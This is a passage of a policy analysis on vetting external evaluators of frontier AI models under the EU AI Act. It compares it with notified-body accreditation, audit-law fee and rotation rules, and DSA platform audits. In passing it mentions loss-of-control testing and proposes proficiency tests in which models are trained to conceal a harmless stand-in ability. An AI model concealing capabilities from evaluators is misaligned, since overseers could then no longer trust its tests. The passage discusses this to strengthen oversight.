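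### When a score becomes a licence

A published score could in effect become a licence, even if the Office doesn't intend it to. A provider could still hire an evaluator with a low score or none, but its lawyers would question the risk. Hiring a top-rated evaluator would be the easiest choice to justify in the Model Report.

New evaluators would suffer most, because they would need a score to get work but could only earn one by working. Safety could also suffer, because if every provider hired the same three highly rated organisations, a mistake in their shared methods could affect every major model at once.

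The Office would also become more reluctant to admit mistakes. If it gave an evaluator its highest grade and that evaluator then missed a serious danger, the provider could say it had relied on the Office's judgement. An evaluator that loses clients over a low grade should be able to contest the grade.

A sensible compromise is for the AI Office to publish the criteria and the minimums, and give each evaluator its own scores in confidence. Each score should cover one risk and expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if key staff leave. Providers could ask candidates to share their scores, so the scores would still act partly as a licence. If the Office wants a real licence, formal accreditation with a right of appeal would be fairer.

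### Experts who work for the Commission

An expert appointed by the Commission to evaluate a model under Article 92 must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only of the model's own provider. Read strictly, this requirement covers even a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission checks this. It must take into account:

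- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months;
- any previous appointment to evaluate models for the Commission.

The expert must remain independent throughout the appointment and declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to. The declaration includes relevant circumstances of close family members. Before the appointment, the Commission also assesses whether the expert has, or has access to, internal and external security protocols.

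"Take into account" is weaker than a ban. If an expert did a €10,000 job for a rival provider nine months ago, the Commission has to consider the contract but may still appoint the expert. The Commission needs this flexibility because nearly everyone who has tested an unreleased model did so under an agreement with a provider. A ban would leave it mostly with experts who had never tested one.

A previous Commission appointment creates no tie to a provider, so its relevance is less obvious. It could matter because the expert might have to review their own earlier conclusions, or because an expert who has evaluated one company's model may know secrets that are valuable to the next company they evaluate. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had complained that the draft did not stop one expert from evaluating several competitors. The final text doesn't stop this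 either, but it requires the Commission to consider it.

### What changed after the consultation

The rules became stricter between the March draft and the final text of July. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft covered contracts over "the 12 months prior to the evaluation". The final version makes 12 months a minimum, so the Commission may look further back. It also adds a declaration of interest. The lack of one was among Uuk's main criticisms of the draft, because members of the scientific panel already had to make one.

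Uuk also compared the draft with other EU agencies' practice. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the past five. Uuk proposed that recent ties to providers should not restrict anyone until August 2028, while the field is small, and that a tie from the previous 12 months should then exclude a person automatically. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

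It also left out his proposed 12-month ban on joining a provider after the appointment. Articles 3 and 4 would let an expert start work for the provider the day after finishing a lenient evaluation. Yet the same regulation requires outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who read the unredacted case file on a provider's behalf to tell the Commission if they join that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. A similar duty for the Commission's own experts would be easy to add and would deter few good candidates.

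Expertise gets much less attention than independence. The Actuarial Association of Europe noted in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) that the draft contained no criteria for technical competence. It wanted some experts to have strong statistical skills and experience in validating models. The final regulation still leaves the selection criteria to each call for experts. The Code therefore describes an external evaluator's expertise in more detail than the regulation describes that of a Commission-appointed expert.

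### How a provider can object

CCIA Europe also argued that providers should be able to object to an expert, because they may know of ties to competitors or past lawsuits that the Commission has missed. The final text lets a provider submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an appointed expert fails the criteria.

The provider cannot veto an appointment, but the Commission may end it if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the requirements. The clause on observations cites the wrong paragraph, which seems to be a drafting error. The Commission may also end the appointment on its own initiative if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence or if security lapses. Articles 3 and 4 do not require the Commission to pause the evaluation while it considers an objection.

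The high bar is reasonable, because a provider under investigation has an incentive to cause delay. But it could lead the Commission to keep an expert despite good but inconclusive evidence of bias, and that expert's findings would be easy to challenge in court. The Commission would therefore be wise to replace an expert on weaker evidence than the clause requires, at least early on, when a replacement causes little disruption.

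### Four routes to an appointment

The Commission normally selects evaluators through a public call for expressions of interest. It may also use a call to build a standing list and choose from it without a further selection procedure. It can hire experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules, which probably suits organisations better than individuals. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators.

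A standing list or a direct appointment could save weeks, which matters if a dangerous model is already on sale. Direct appointment skips only the call, so a panel member still has to pass the same independence check as any other expert.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointment, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models and that experts should be independent of the Commission. The first argument is weak, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The concern about impartiality is better founded, because a majority of the panel can issue the alert that leads to an evaluation, and a member who voted for the alert might then evaluate the model and want to be proved right.

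Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, the Commission must check whether evaluating a model could affect a member's existing work for the panel. If it could, the member gives up the panel task. The rules require no matching check on whether the panel work could bias the evaluation, though the general duty of objectivity should cover it.

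The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has already contributed to questions the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. A member who helped write those questions would know the subject well and could probably still evaluate either company's model fairly, but someone who had pressed for an alert about the model being evaluated would be a worse choice.

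### The rule for panel members

Throughout their terms, panel members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Without that last condition, the rule would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription, which is a contract with a provider but isn't generally seen as compromising independence.

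Members must update their declarations of interest whenever their circumstances change, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations with the members' CVs. The panel's rule sets no fixed period for past ties, so it is looser on them than the rule for Article 92 experts.

| | External evaluator under the Code | Commission-appointed expert | Scientific panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be independent of | The signatory, its subsidiaries and associates | Any provider | Any provider |
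| Current contract with a provider | Allowed if it creates no dependence or control | Counts against independence | Not allowed if it could affect independence |
| Past contracts | No rule | At least 12 months, taken into account | No fixed period |
| Close family | No rule | In the declaration of interest | In the declaration of interest |
| Publication of interests | No rule | No rule in Articles 3 and 4 | Required |
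| Security | Appropriate protocols | The Commission assesses protocols | Confidentiality declaration and EU rules on sensitive information |
| Who decides on removal | The provider | The Commission | The Commission |

### Should the stricter rules guide the Code?

The AI Office kept the regimes separate when it planned the July workshop, since the European Commission's call excluded the requirements for panel members and Article 92 experts from the discussion. The Office could still apply the same ideas to both regimes, but the exclusion suggests that it expects the requirements to differ.

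They have to differ on contracts. The Code requires "contractual safeguards" for an external evaluator's freedom, so an evaluator normally has a contract with the provider whose model it tests. If every contract from the past 12 months counted against an evaluator, it would be judged less independent for doing its job. Requiring independence from all providers would be just as unworkable, because a professional evaluator with only one client is in a worse position than one with six.

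The difference in roles also justifies stricter independence requirements for Commission-appointed experts than for external evaluators. A Commission-appointed expert may supply evidence for a large fine, and the provider cannot refuse the evaluation. An external evaluator adds to tests that the provider must run anyway, and the AI Office can question the result.

Still, the Code's phrase "suitable conflict of interest policies" needs a definition, and the Commission's criteria for its own evaluations now show what it considers relevant. Its list of shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources would help identify the kinds of dependence that the Code leaves undefined. The Office could also expect an evaluator under the Code to declare its contracts with any provider over the past 12 months. Declaring a contract would not disqualify the evaluator, but it would lead to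 questions about the contract's size and terms.

The Code would improve most by covering evaluators' ties to rivals of the model's developer. The Commission would have to consider Anthropic's stake in Goodfire before appointing Goodfire to evaluate an OpenAI model, but the Code's definition does not cover that stake. The Office could now ask evaluators to disclose such ties, and use the Commission's rule as a model when it reviews the Code.

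Evaluators also have a practical reason to keep records of these ties. If only three organisations can test for loss of control and all three have worked for a provider in the past year, the Commission will have to appoint one of them or go without an external evaluator. It will probably prefer the one that can show exactly how much each provider paid it and for what work.

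## Accreditation on the model of notified bodies

If the AI Office's scores became in effect a licence, evaluators would deserve a formal procedure with published requirements and a right of appeal. EU product law has had such a procedure for private testers for decades. Member states designate these testers, called notified bodies, to check certain products, such as pacemakers and lifts, before sale.

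The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some high-risk AI systems, which are products and services used in sensitive areas. Notified bodies do not test general-purpose models, and an external evaluator does not need to be one. Many high-risk systems do not need a notified body either. Under Article 43, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that sells recruitment software checks its own compliance, while some biometric systems need an outside check.

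### From application to withdrawal

An organisation becomes a notified body under the Act in four steps:

1. It applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, and lists the types of AI system it can assess.
2. It attaches a certificate from a national accreditation body confirming that it meets the requirements of Article 31. If it has no certificate, it must prove this with other documents.
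3. If the authority agrees, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if there is a certificate, and two months if there is not.
4. If nobody objects, the organisation may start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

Accreditation is therefore an expert finding that an organisation is competent, while designation is a government's permission to do a particular job.

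The authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation after giving the body a chance to respond. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can do so. The authority also makes the body withdraw any certificates the body should not have issued. The Code has no such procedure for past reports by an evaluator that turns out to be unqualified, though a provider might have to update a Model Report that relied on them.

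*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the procedure in July 2026 but left Article 31 unchanged. An organisation can now use one application to seek designation under both a product law and the AI Act, where the product law allows it. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may check the AI in those products for now, but must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

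The amendments also introduced codes for the types of AI a body may assess. One covers "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". A body with this code could assess a biometric product built on the model behind a chatbot, but the code does not authorise it to assess whether the model itself could help someone make a weapon.

### Article 31 beside the Code

Article 31 is more detailed than the Code on almost every point.

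| Subject | Notified body (Article 31) | External evaluator (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Must be independent of | The provider, its competitors and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system | The signatory, its subsidiaries and associates |
| Other work | No direct part in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, and no conflicting consultancy | No specific rule |
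| Competence | Enough permanently available technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff | Significant expertise in the risk, and experience in model evaluation |
| Confidentiality | Professional secrecy, except towards the authorities | An agreement, if the work needs confidential information |
| Security | "Suitable cybersecurity requirements" | Appropriate protocols |
| Liability insurance | Required, unless the state is liable | Not required |
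| Location | Established under a member state's law | No rule |

The rule on competitors would fill the largest gap in the Code's definition of independence. It would make Anthropic's stake in Goodfire a problem for any Goodfire evaluation of an OpenAI model, and would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from serving as each other's evaluators. The rule on consultancy would bar a firm from testing a safeguard it had helped to build. Article 31 lets a notified body use the systems it assesses where its operations need them, so an evaluator could presumably still write its code with a provider's model.

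Other rules for notified bodies would suit AI evaluators poorly. Notified bodies must keep what they learn confidential unless the law requires disclosure, whereas METR and Apollo Research publish findings about the companies they assess. The confidentiality rule would need an exception for publication, or accredited evaluators would publish less than they do now. The requirement to be established in the EU would also exclude METR, which is based in California, unless it set up a European subsidiary or the EU made an agreement with the United States under Article 39.

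Insurance is harder still, because an insurer can estimate the cost of a faulty lift from past accidents but has no comparable record of evaluators wrongly finding that a model could not help with a biological attack. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that insurers have little basis for covering even ordinary AI assurance. A modest compulsory policy could cover lost data and careless testing, but no evaluator could buy cover for a catastrophe.

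### What the EU would have to add

Compulsory accreditation would need a new legal basis, because the Act's rules on notified bodies are in its chapter on high-risk systems and the duties on systemic-risk models are in a separate chapter. A voluntary scheme would need much less. National accreditation bodies already accredit laboratories that are not legally required to be accredited, and the AI Office could say in guidance that it will normally accept an accredited evaluator as qualified to perform the tests listed on its accreditation certificate.

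An accreditor also needs a standard to judge applicants against. Articles 40 and 41 of the Act let the Commission request European standards on the duties of model providers, or write common specifications if none arrive. A standard for evaluators would have to settle other matters, such as how hard an evaluator must try to elicit a dangerous ability before reporting that the model lacks it. The international network's guidance for third-party evaluators could supply part of the text, but it leaves out red-teaming and AI agents.

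The main shortage is probably of accreditors who understand frontier models. Accreditors normally send experts in the field to watch an applicant at work, but most experts on loss of control work for a provider, the applicant or one of its rivals. Each member state has one national accreditation body, and the 27 bodies could hardly all find suitable assessors. If only some were strict, evaluators could apply through a subsidiary in a country with a more lenient body. A single accreditor for the whole EU, with technical help from the AI Office, seems much more realistic.

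### Laboratory and inspection standards

Two international standards are the most likely basis for accreditation. The first, ISO/IEC 17025, is for testing laboratories. The accreditor checks that the laboratory is impartial, that its staff are competent, and that it has validated its methods for their intended use. It also checks that the laboratory estimates the uncertainty in its results and keeps records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. The certificate covers only a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water is not automatically accredited to measure it in toys.

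ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, where the result depends more on professional judgement, as when an inspector decides whether a lift is safe. It therefore puts more weight on whether different inspectors would reach the same conclusion. The 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies by independence. Bodies in the strictest class, type A, may have no part in designing, supplying or using the things they inspect.

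A systemic-risk evaluation involves both testing and inspection. Running 300 biology questions and reporting a score with error bars resembles laboratory testing. Deciding from transcripts, scores and expert opinion whether the model would help a novice in practice is closer to inspection. An evaluator might need accreditation for both, or accreditation under a single scheme that combines elements of each.

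Neither certificate would prove that a test measures the risk it is meant to measure. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that an evaluator may properly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion drawn from it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation, but validating a test requires knowing what a valid one looks like, and nobody yet knows this for many risks such as deception or persuasion.

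Proficiency testing partly addresses this problem. Forensic laboratories receive samples whose contents the organiser already knows, and Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for AI evaluators, hidden among their ordinary work if possible. An organiser could train ten small models to conceal a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability and ask evaluators to find it. If the pass mark were seven out of ten, an evaluator that detects such abilities 90% of the time would pass about 99% of the time, one that detects them 70% of the time would pass about two-thirds of the time, and one that detects them 40% of the time would pass about 5% of the time. The test therefore separates good evaluators from bad ones better than it ranks those in the middle.

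Most current accreditation in AI concerns how companies manage AI rather than how models are tested. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks. A certifying firm could be very good at checking those procedures without ever having tested a model.

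### Breast implants and the *Schmitt* case

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, as EU rules required. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. The manufacturer was by then insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using approved silicone. The German court asked the EU's highest court what a notified body had to do, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) summarises the answer:

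- Notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records.
- If there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.
- Their involvement was meant to protect the people who used the devices, but national law decided whether those people could claim compensation.

Compensation has been slow and uneven. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and that about 2,700 women were due compensation. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that another French appeal court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each in 2023. But TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes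 that French appeal courts had reached very different results in 2021, and the disputes went on to the country's supreme court. The threat of a lawsuit 13 years later may make evaluators somewhat more careful, but it is too distant to replace regular checks on their work.

TÜV Rheinland audited the manufacturer's quality system while the manufacturer put different silicone into the product. AI evaluators face a similar problem. They test the version that the provider supplies, and normally cannot tell whether the released version has the same safeguards. They could rerun a sample of their tests on the public model without warning, at little cost. A scheme for accrediting evaluators should require this from the start, because *Schmitt* suggests that courts will not read such a duty into vague wording.

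PIP had also chosen its notified body, and manufacturers still normally choose theirs. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a biometric system that needs an outside check may usually choose any notified body. Accreditation would therefore not remove evaluators' incentive to be lenient, just as certification did not remove it for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

Under one exception in the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is responsible for the outside check when a company builds certain high-risk systems on its own general-purpose model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. The arrangement covers few systems and no models, but it shows that EU law can make a company pay for a test without letting it hire the tester. The same approach could work for external evaluators.

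### When strict rules leave too few testers

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's stricter medical-device rules. Existing notified bodies had to seek designation again under those rules, and only about 20 had obtained it when the rules began to apply in May 2021, far fewer than under the old rules. Manufacturers had trouble getting certificates in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals.

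The European Commission listed delays in designating the bodies that check high-risk AI systems among its reasons for amending the AI Act. The amendments postponed most duties for those systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

Under the Code, a shortage of accredited evaluators would not delay any models. If the AI Office accepted only accredited evaluators before any existed, no provider could find one, and every provider could go ahead without an outside test. Medical-device makers lose sales when no notified body is free, which gives them a reason to want more notified bodies. AI providers would have no such reason to want more evaluators, so any accreditation requirement should start only when enough evaluators are accredited for each risk.

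### The case for starting now

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build, because clients cannot tell from outside whether a firm is competent. According to Fathom, large companies that want an AI evaluation tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. Published requirements would give an unknown university group a way to show its competence without having contacts at a provider.

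Avani Desai makes the argument most directly, though she has a commercial interest in it as chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord of September 2026 because it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

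That is true, and the Code has a milder version of the same problem, since it does not say how much expertise is "significant". But requiring assessors to be accredited would benefit firms like Schellman, which already know how to pass an accreditor's checks, more than a group of ten researchers with no compliance department. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background is enough for every part of the job. She also recommends accreditation only "where appropriate". Her argument supports public criteria much better than it supports mandatory accreditation.

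The think tank interface, which does not sell such a service, wants the AI Office to create a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators under the Code, partly so that providers will trust evaluators with sensitive information. This may be the most practical benefit, because a security check that every provider accepted would spare small evaluators from answering a different questionnaire for each client.

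### What a certificate could hide

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warns that a poorly designed system of external assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accreditation scheme could fail in the same way if it covered only the tests that are easy to standardise. A provider could then advertise a clean report from an accredited evaluator that had run question sets but never tested the model as an agent.

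The group's researchers also fear a "monoculture" among evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues quote them on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often share networks and ideas about which risks matter. Accreditation could make this worse, because the assessors would come from the same small circle and might treat its habits as the standard for good work. To counter this, the accreditor could include people from medicine, weapons control and computer security on its panels, and accept a new method if the applicant can show that it finds planted abilities.

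Another objection is timing. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. A standard written in 2027 might describe the tests of 2026, and evaluators would have a reason to keep using those tests because their certificates would cover no others. Frontier evaluators would therefore need a "flexible scope" from the start. Some accreditors already grant this to laboratories, allowing them to change methods within a defined field without applying again.

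### Britain's choice to begin with people

The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, also had to decide what to certify or accredit across the country's whole AI assurance market, which its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put at more than 524 companies. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, DSIT weighed three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals and voluntary standards, and left the other two as longer-term goals. BCS, the British professional body for computing, now leads that work in a consortium, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

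Starting with individuals makes sense in a young field, because skills last longer than methods. It also fits the Code, whose indicative qualifications in Appendix 3.4 all describe what individuals have done. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that professions usually develop training, codes of conduct and membership bodies as well as certificates. A code of conduct could cover friendships and employment discussions that an organisation's accreditation would miss.

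But the British order does not suit the Code's other conditions. Certifying all of an evaluator's staff would not show whether the organisation depends on a provider's money or can protect an unreleased model. An accreditor could also check these conditions soonest, because checking accounts, contracts and security controls does not require new science.

### Licensed verification organisations in the United States

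American lawmakers have moved faster. Several laws and bills from 2026 concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed or officially designated to check whether AI meets set criteria. Illinois requires audits but does not use licences. Kalkar and colleagues list the main versions. Some of the authors have an interest of their own; Rumman Chowdhury, for example, also runs an evaluation company.

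| Law or proposal | Who approves the evaluator | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted | A state agency, for a pilot of up to five | No |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July | The US Department of Commerce | Yes, the largest frontier developers, every six months |

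California licenses evaluators but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois requires external evaluation without a licensing scheme. The Code is closer to Illinois's approach, though its duty comes from a voluntary agreement and has exemptions. California's approach is safer to try, because a poor licensing test would do limited damage while developers could still hire unlicensed evaluators. However, few developers may want a strict licensed evaluator if they are not required to use one.

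Some proposals give companies or evaluators legal benefits. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case. A federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which is nearly the opposite of the EU's insurance rule. Some protection is reasonable, because an honest evaluator can miss a danger that nobody knew how to find. But immunity for negligence would have protected an auditor that never looked at a manufacturer's invoices.

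Kalkar and colleagues recommend designating evaluators in stages. The approving body would first assess what it can already verify, such as expertise and documented quality controls, and assess validated methods later. Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, and the approving body would review a sample of finished evaluations, much as audit oversight bodies do with auditors' files. Small evaluators would face lighter paperwork.

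Voluntary accreditation seems better for the EU than either waiting or copying Article 31 in full. The first certificates could cover independence, security, record-keeping and simple question-set tests. Red-teaming and agent tests could be added once trials using models with planted abilities had shown that the accreditor can distinguish good evaluations from bad ones. Until then, each certificate should state prominently which kinds of test it does not cover, so that a provider cannot present a narrow approval as a general one.

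## Supervision on the model of financial auditors

Financial auditors need a licence, as notified bodies need a designation, but audit law relies more on controlling them while they work. Because a company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, the law tries to protect the auditor's independence with rules on fees, non-audit services and length of engagement. A public authority also inspects the auditors' work.

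The main EU law on financial audits is Regulation 537/2014, which covers audits of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. One of its stated aims is to reduce conflicts of interest that arise because the audited company "selects and pays the auditor". External evaluators under the Code have much the same relationship with the AI providers whose models they evaluate.

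### Fees, side business and inspections

The table gives the main rules as the EU adopted them in 2014.

| Subject | Rule for auditors of public-interest entities |
|---|---|
| Audit fee | May not depend on the result |
| Banned side services | Include bookkeeping, payroll, any part in management, and designing controls over financial information |
| Other side services | After three years in a row, at most 70% of the client's average audit fee over those years |
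| Dependence on one client | Extra checks if the client supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for three years in a row |
| Choice of auditor | After a tender, the client's audit committee names at least two candidates and justifies its preference |
| Length of service | Ten years, then a four-year gap; member states may allow 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Inspection by a public authority | At least every three years, or six if the auditor's public-interest clients are all small or medium-sized |

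Some of these rules would fill gaps in the Code. For example, the rule on naming two candidates would settle whether a provider has to compare evaluators before choosing one.

The 70% cap would help with evaluators that also sell products. If a provider paid an average of €400,000 a year for evaluations, the evaluator could sell it at most €280,000 of other services a year. A company like Apollo Research could then not earn more from licensing monitoring software to a provider than from testing that provider's models. The EU cap only takes effect after three years of non-audit services, and most relationships between evaluators and providers are younger than that, so an AI version should apply from the first contract.

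Auditors must also report suspected fraud or other irregularities to the company and, if it does not investigate, to the authorities. A confidentiality clause cannot prevent a report made in good faith. Appendix 3.5 has no similar rule for evaluators, so an evaluator that found a provider hiding a serious danger would have to rely on whatever exceptions its contract contained.

### Seven clients in a market of 5 to 15

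The 15% test is much harder to apply to AI. An evaluator whose income comes entirely from equal client fees would need at least seven clients to stay below the limit, because each of six clients would supply 16.7% of its income and each of seven would supply 14.3%. But the chairs responsible for the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers in all.

With five providers, no such evaluator could pass. With 15, each evaluator would need seven as clients, nearly half the total. If every provider hired one evaluator for cyber-attack risk, only two evaluators could have that many clients, or four if every provider hired two.

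A strict 15% limit would make each evaluator less dependent on any one provider, but would concentrate the work in a few organisations. Each of them would hold the secrets of half the industry, and a weakness in its methods would affect half the industry's models.

Fees are also unlikely to be equal. If one provider released more models and paid twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator would need 12 other clients to keep that provider below 15% of its total fees.

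Other income makes the test easier to pass. If grants supplied 60% of an evaluator's income, three clients paying equal fees would each supply only 13.3%. The EU test compares a client's fees with the firm's total fees, so an AI version would have to include grants in the total. Work for companies that don't develop frontier models, such as testing banks' chatbots, would also help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual limits of 10% or 15% suit such a small market, and suggest that a higher limit may be needed.

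The EU test is milder than it sounds, because exceeding 15% does not disqualify an auditor straight away:

1. After three years above the limit, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards.
2. The committee considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out.
3. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

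A new evaluator would thus have about five years to find more clients. That seems workable, but an AI provider's audit committee is the wrong body to make the decision. The committee protects shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. But if an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, most of the harm may fall on people who own no shares in the provider.

The AI Office would be a better judge. It could require an evaluator to disclose its dependence on a client at 15%, and then ask whether the evaluator could survive losing that client. Auditors already send their supervisor a yearly list of their public-interest clients and the revenue from each, and evaluators could easily do the same.

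### Enron and Wirecard

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped to design, and it rewarded its staff for keeping clients satisfied.

Only one of the two EU fee limits would have constrained Andersen's work for Enron. The 70% cap would have limited consulting fees to about $17.5 million on an audit fee of about $25 million. But Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, far below the 15% threshold. The staff who served Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. An AI evaluator with ten clients could have the same problem if one team worked for a single provider and would lose their jobs if the contract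 ended. The AI Office should therefore ask about the team's dependence as well as the organisation's.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. But Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and pay too little attention to detail.

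Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion of cash listed in its accounts could not be found. The EU's audit regulation had applied for four years by then. Brundage and colleagues cite the case as an example of how the pressure to keep large clients can distort an auditor's incentives. It is also a reason not to expect too much from technical standards, because whether money is in a bank account is one of the simplest things to define in an audit.

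### Does rotation help?

The EU regulation limits how long a firm may audit the same client. It also requires the partners in charge of an audit to step down after seven years and wait three years before returning. The aim is to stop auditors from becoming too familiar with the people they check.

Gujarat's three-year limit on pollution auditors did not prevent false reports, which suggests that rotation does little if the client picks the replacement. The Italian study suggests that an auditor's hope of reappointment does more harm than familiarity with the client. However, neither study tested rotation on its own.

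If the hope of renewal threatens auditors' independence more than long tenure does, the EU's ten-year limit on audit engagements addresses the smaller problem. The minimum engagement is one year, so an auditor could need nine renewals to serve the full ten years, and each gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. A ten-year limit would also hardly restrict AI evaluators, because the field is so young. A short, non-renewable term would suit them better.

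When auditors rotate, audit law gives the incoming auditor access to some of its predecessor's reports so that less knowledge is lost. An outgoing AI evaluator could likewise hand over its logs and a list of unresolved concerns.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The closest EU precedent for outside evaluation of AI is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law.

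Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, an auditor must:

- be independent of the platform and free of conflicts of interest;
- have sold the platform no other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and promise to sell none in the 12 months after;
- have audited the platform for no more than ten years in a row;
- accept no fee that depends on the result;
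- have proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence;
- have proven objectivity and professional ethics.

The ban on selling other services to the provider for 12 months after the audit is the most useful addition to the Code's conditions, because an auditor might otherwise write a mild report to win that business. For example, an evaluator that tested a provider's safeguards in March would not be allowed to sell that provider better ones in June.

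*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires each organisation sharing an audit to be independent, but they need the required expertise only jointly. The same rule would be sensible for a virologist and an engineering firm who evaluate a model together. The contract between platform and auditor must be attached to the audit report, so readers can see what the auditor agreed to. However, the platform itself checks whether its auditor meets the conditions, just as a provider does under the Code.

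One AI provider, OpenAI, is now subject to both regimes. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the delegated regulation's timetable, OpenAI's first DSA audit report should be ready by about the end of 2027.

### What the platform audits found

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms.

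A single breach is enough to make the overall opinion in a Digital Services Act audit negative, so the overall results can look severe. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits*, published by KPMG, reports that in the second round, in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only one received a fully positive one. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, Albert found that most first-round conclusions were positive, sometimes with comments, and that only X received a negative one.

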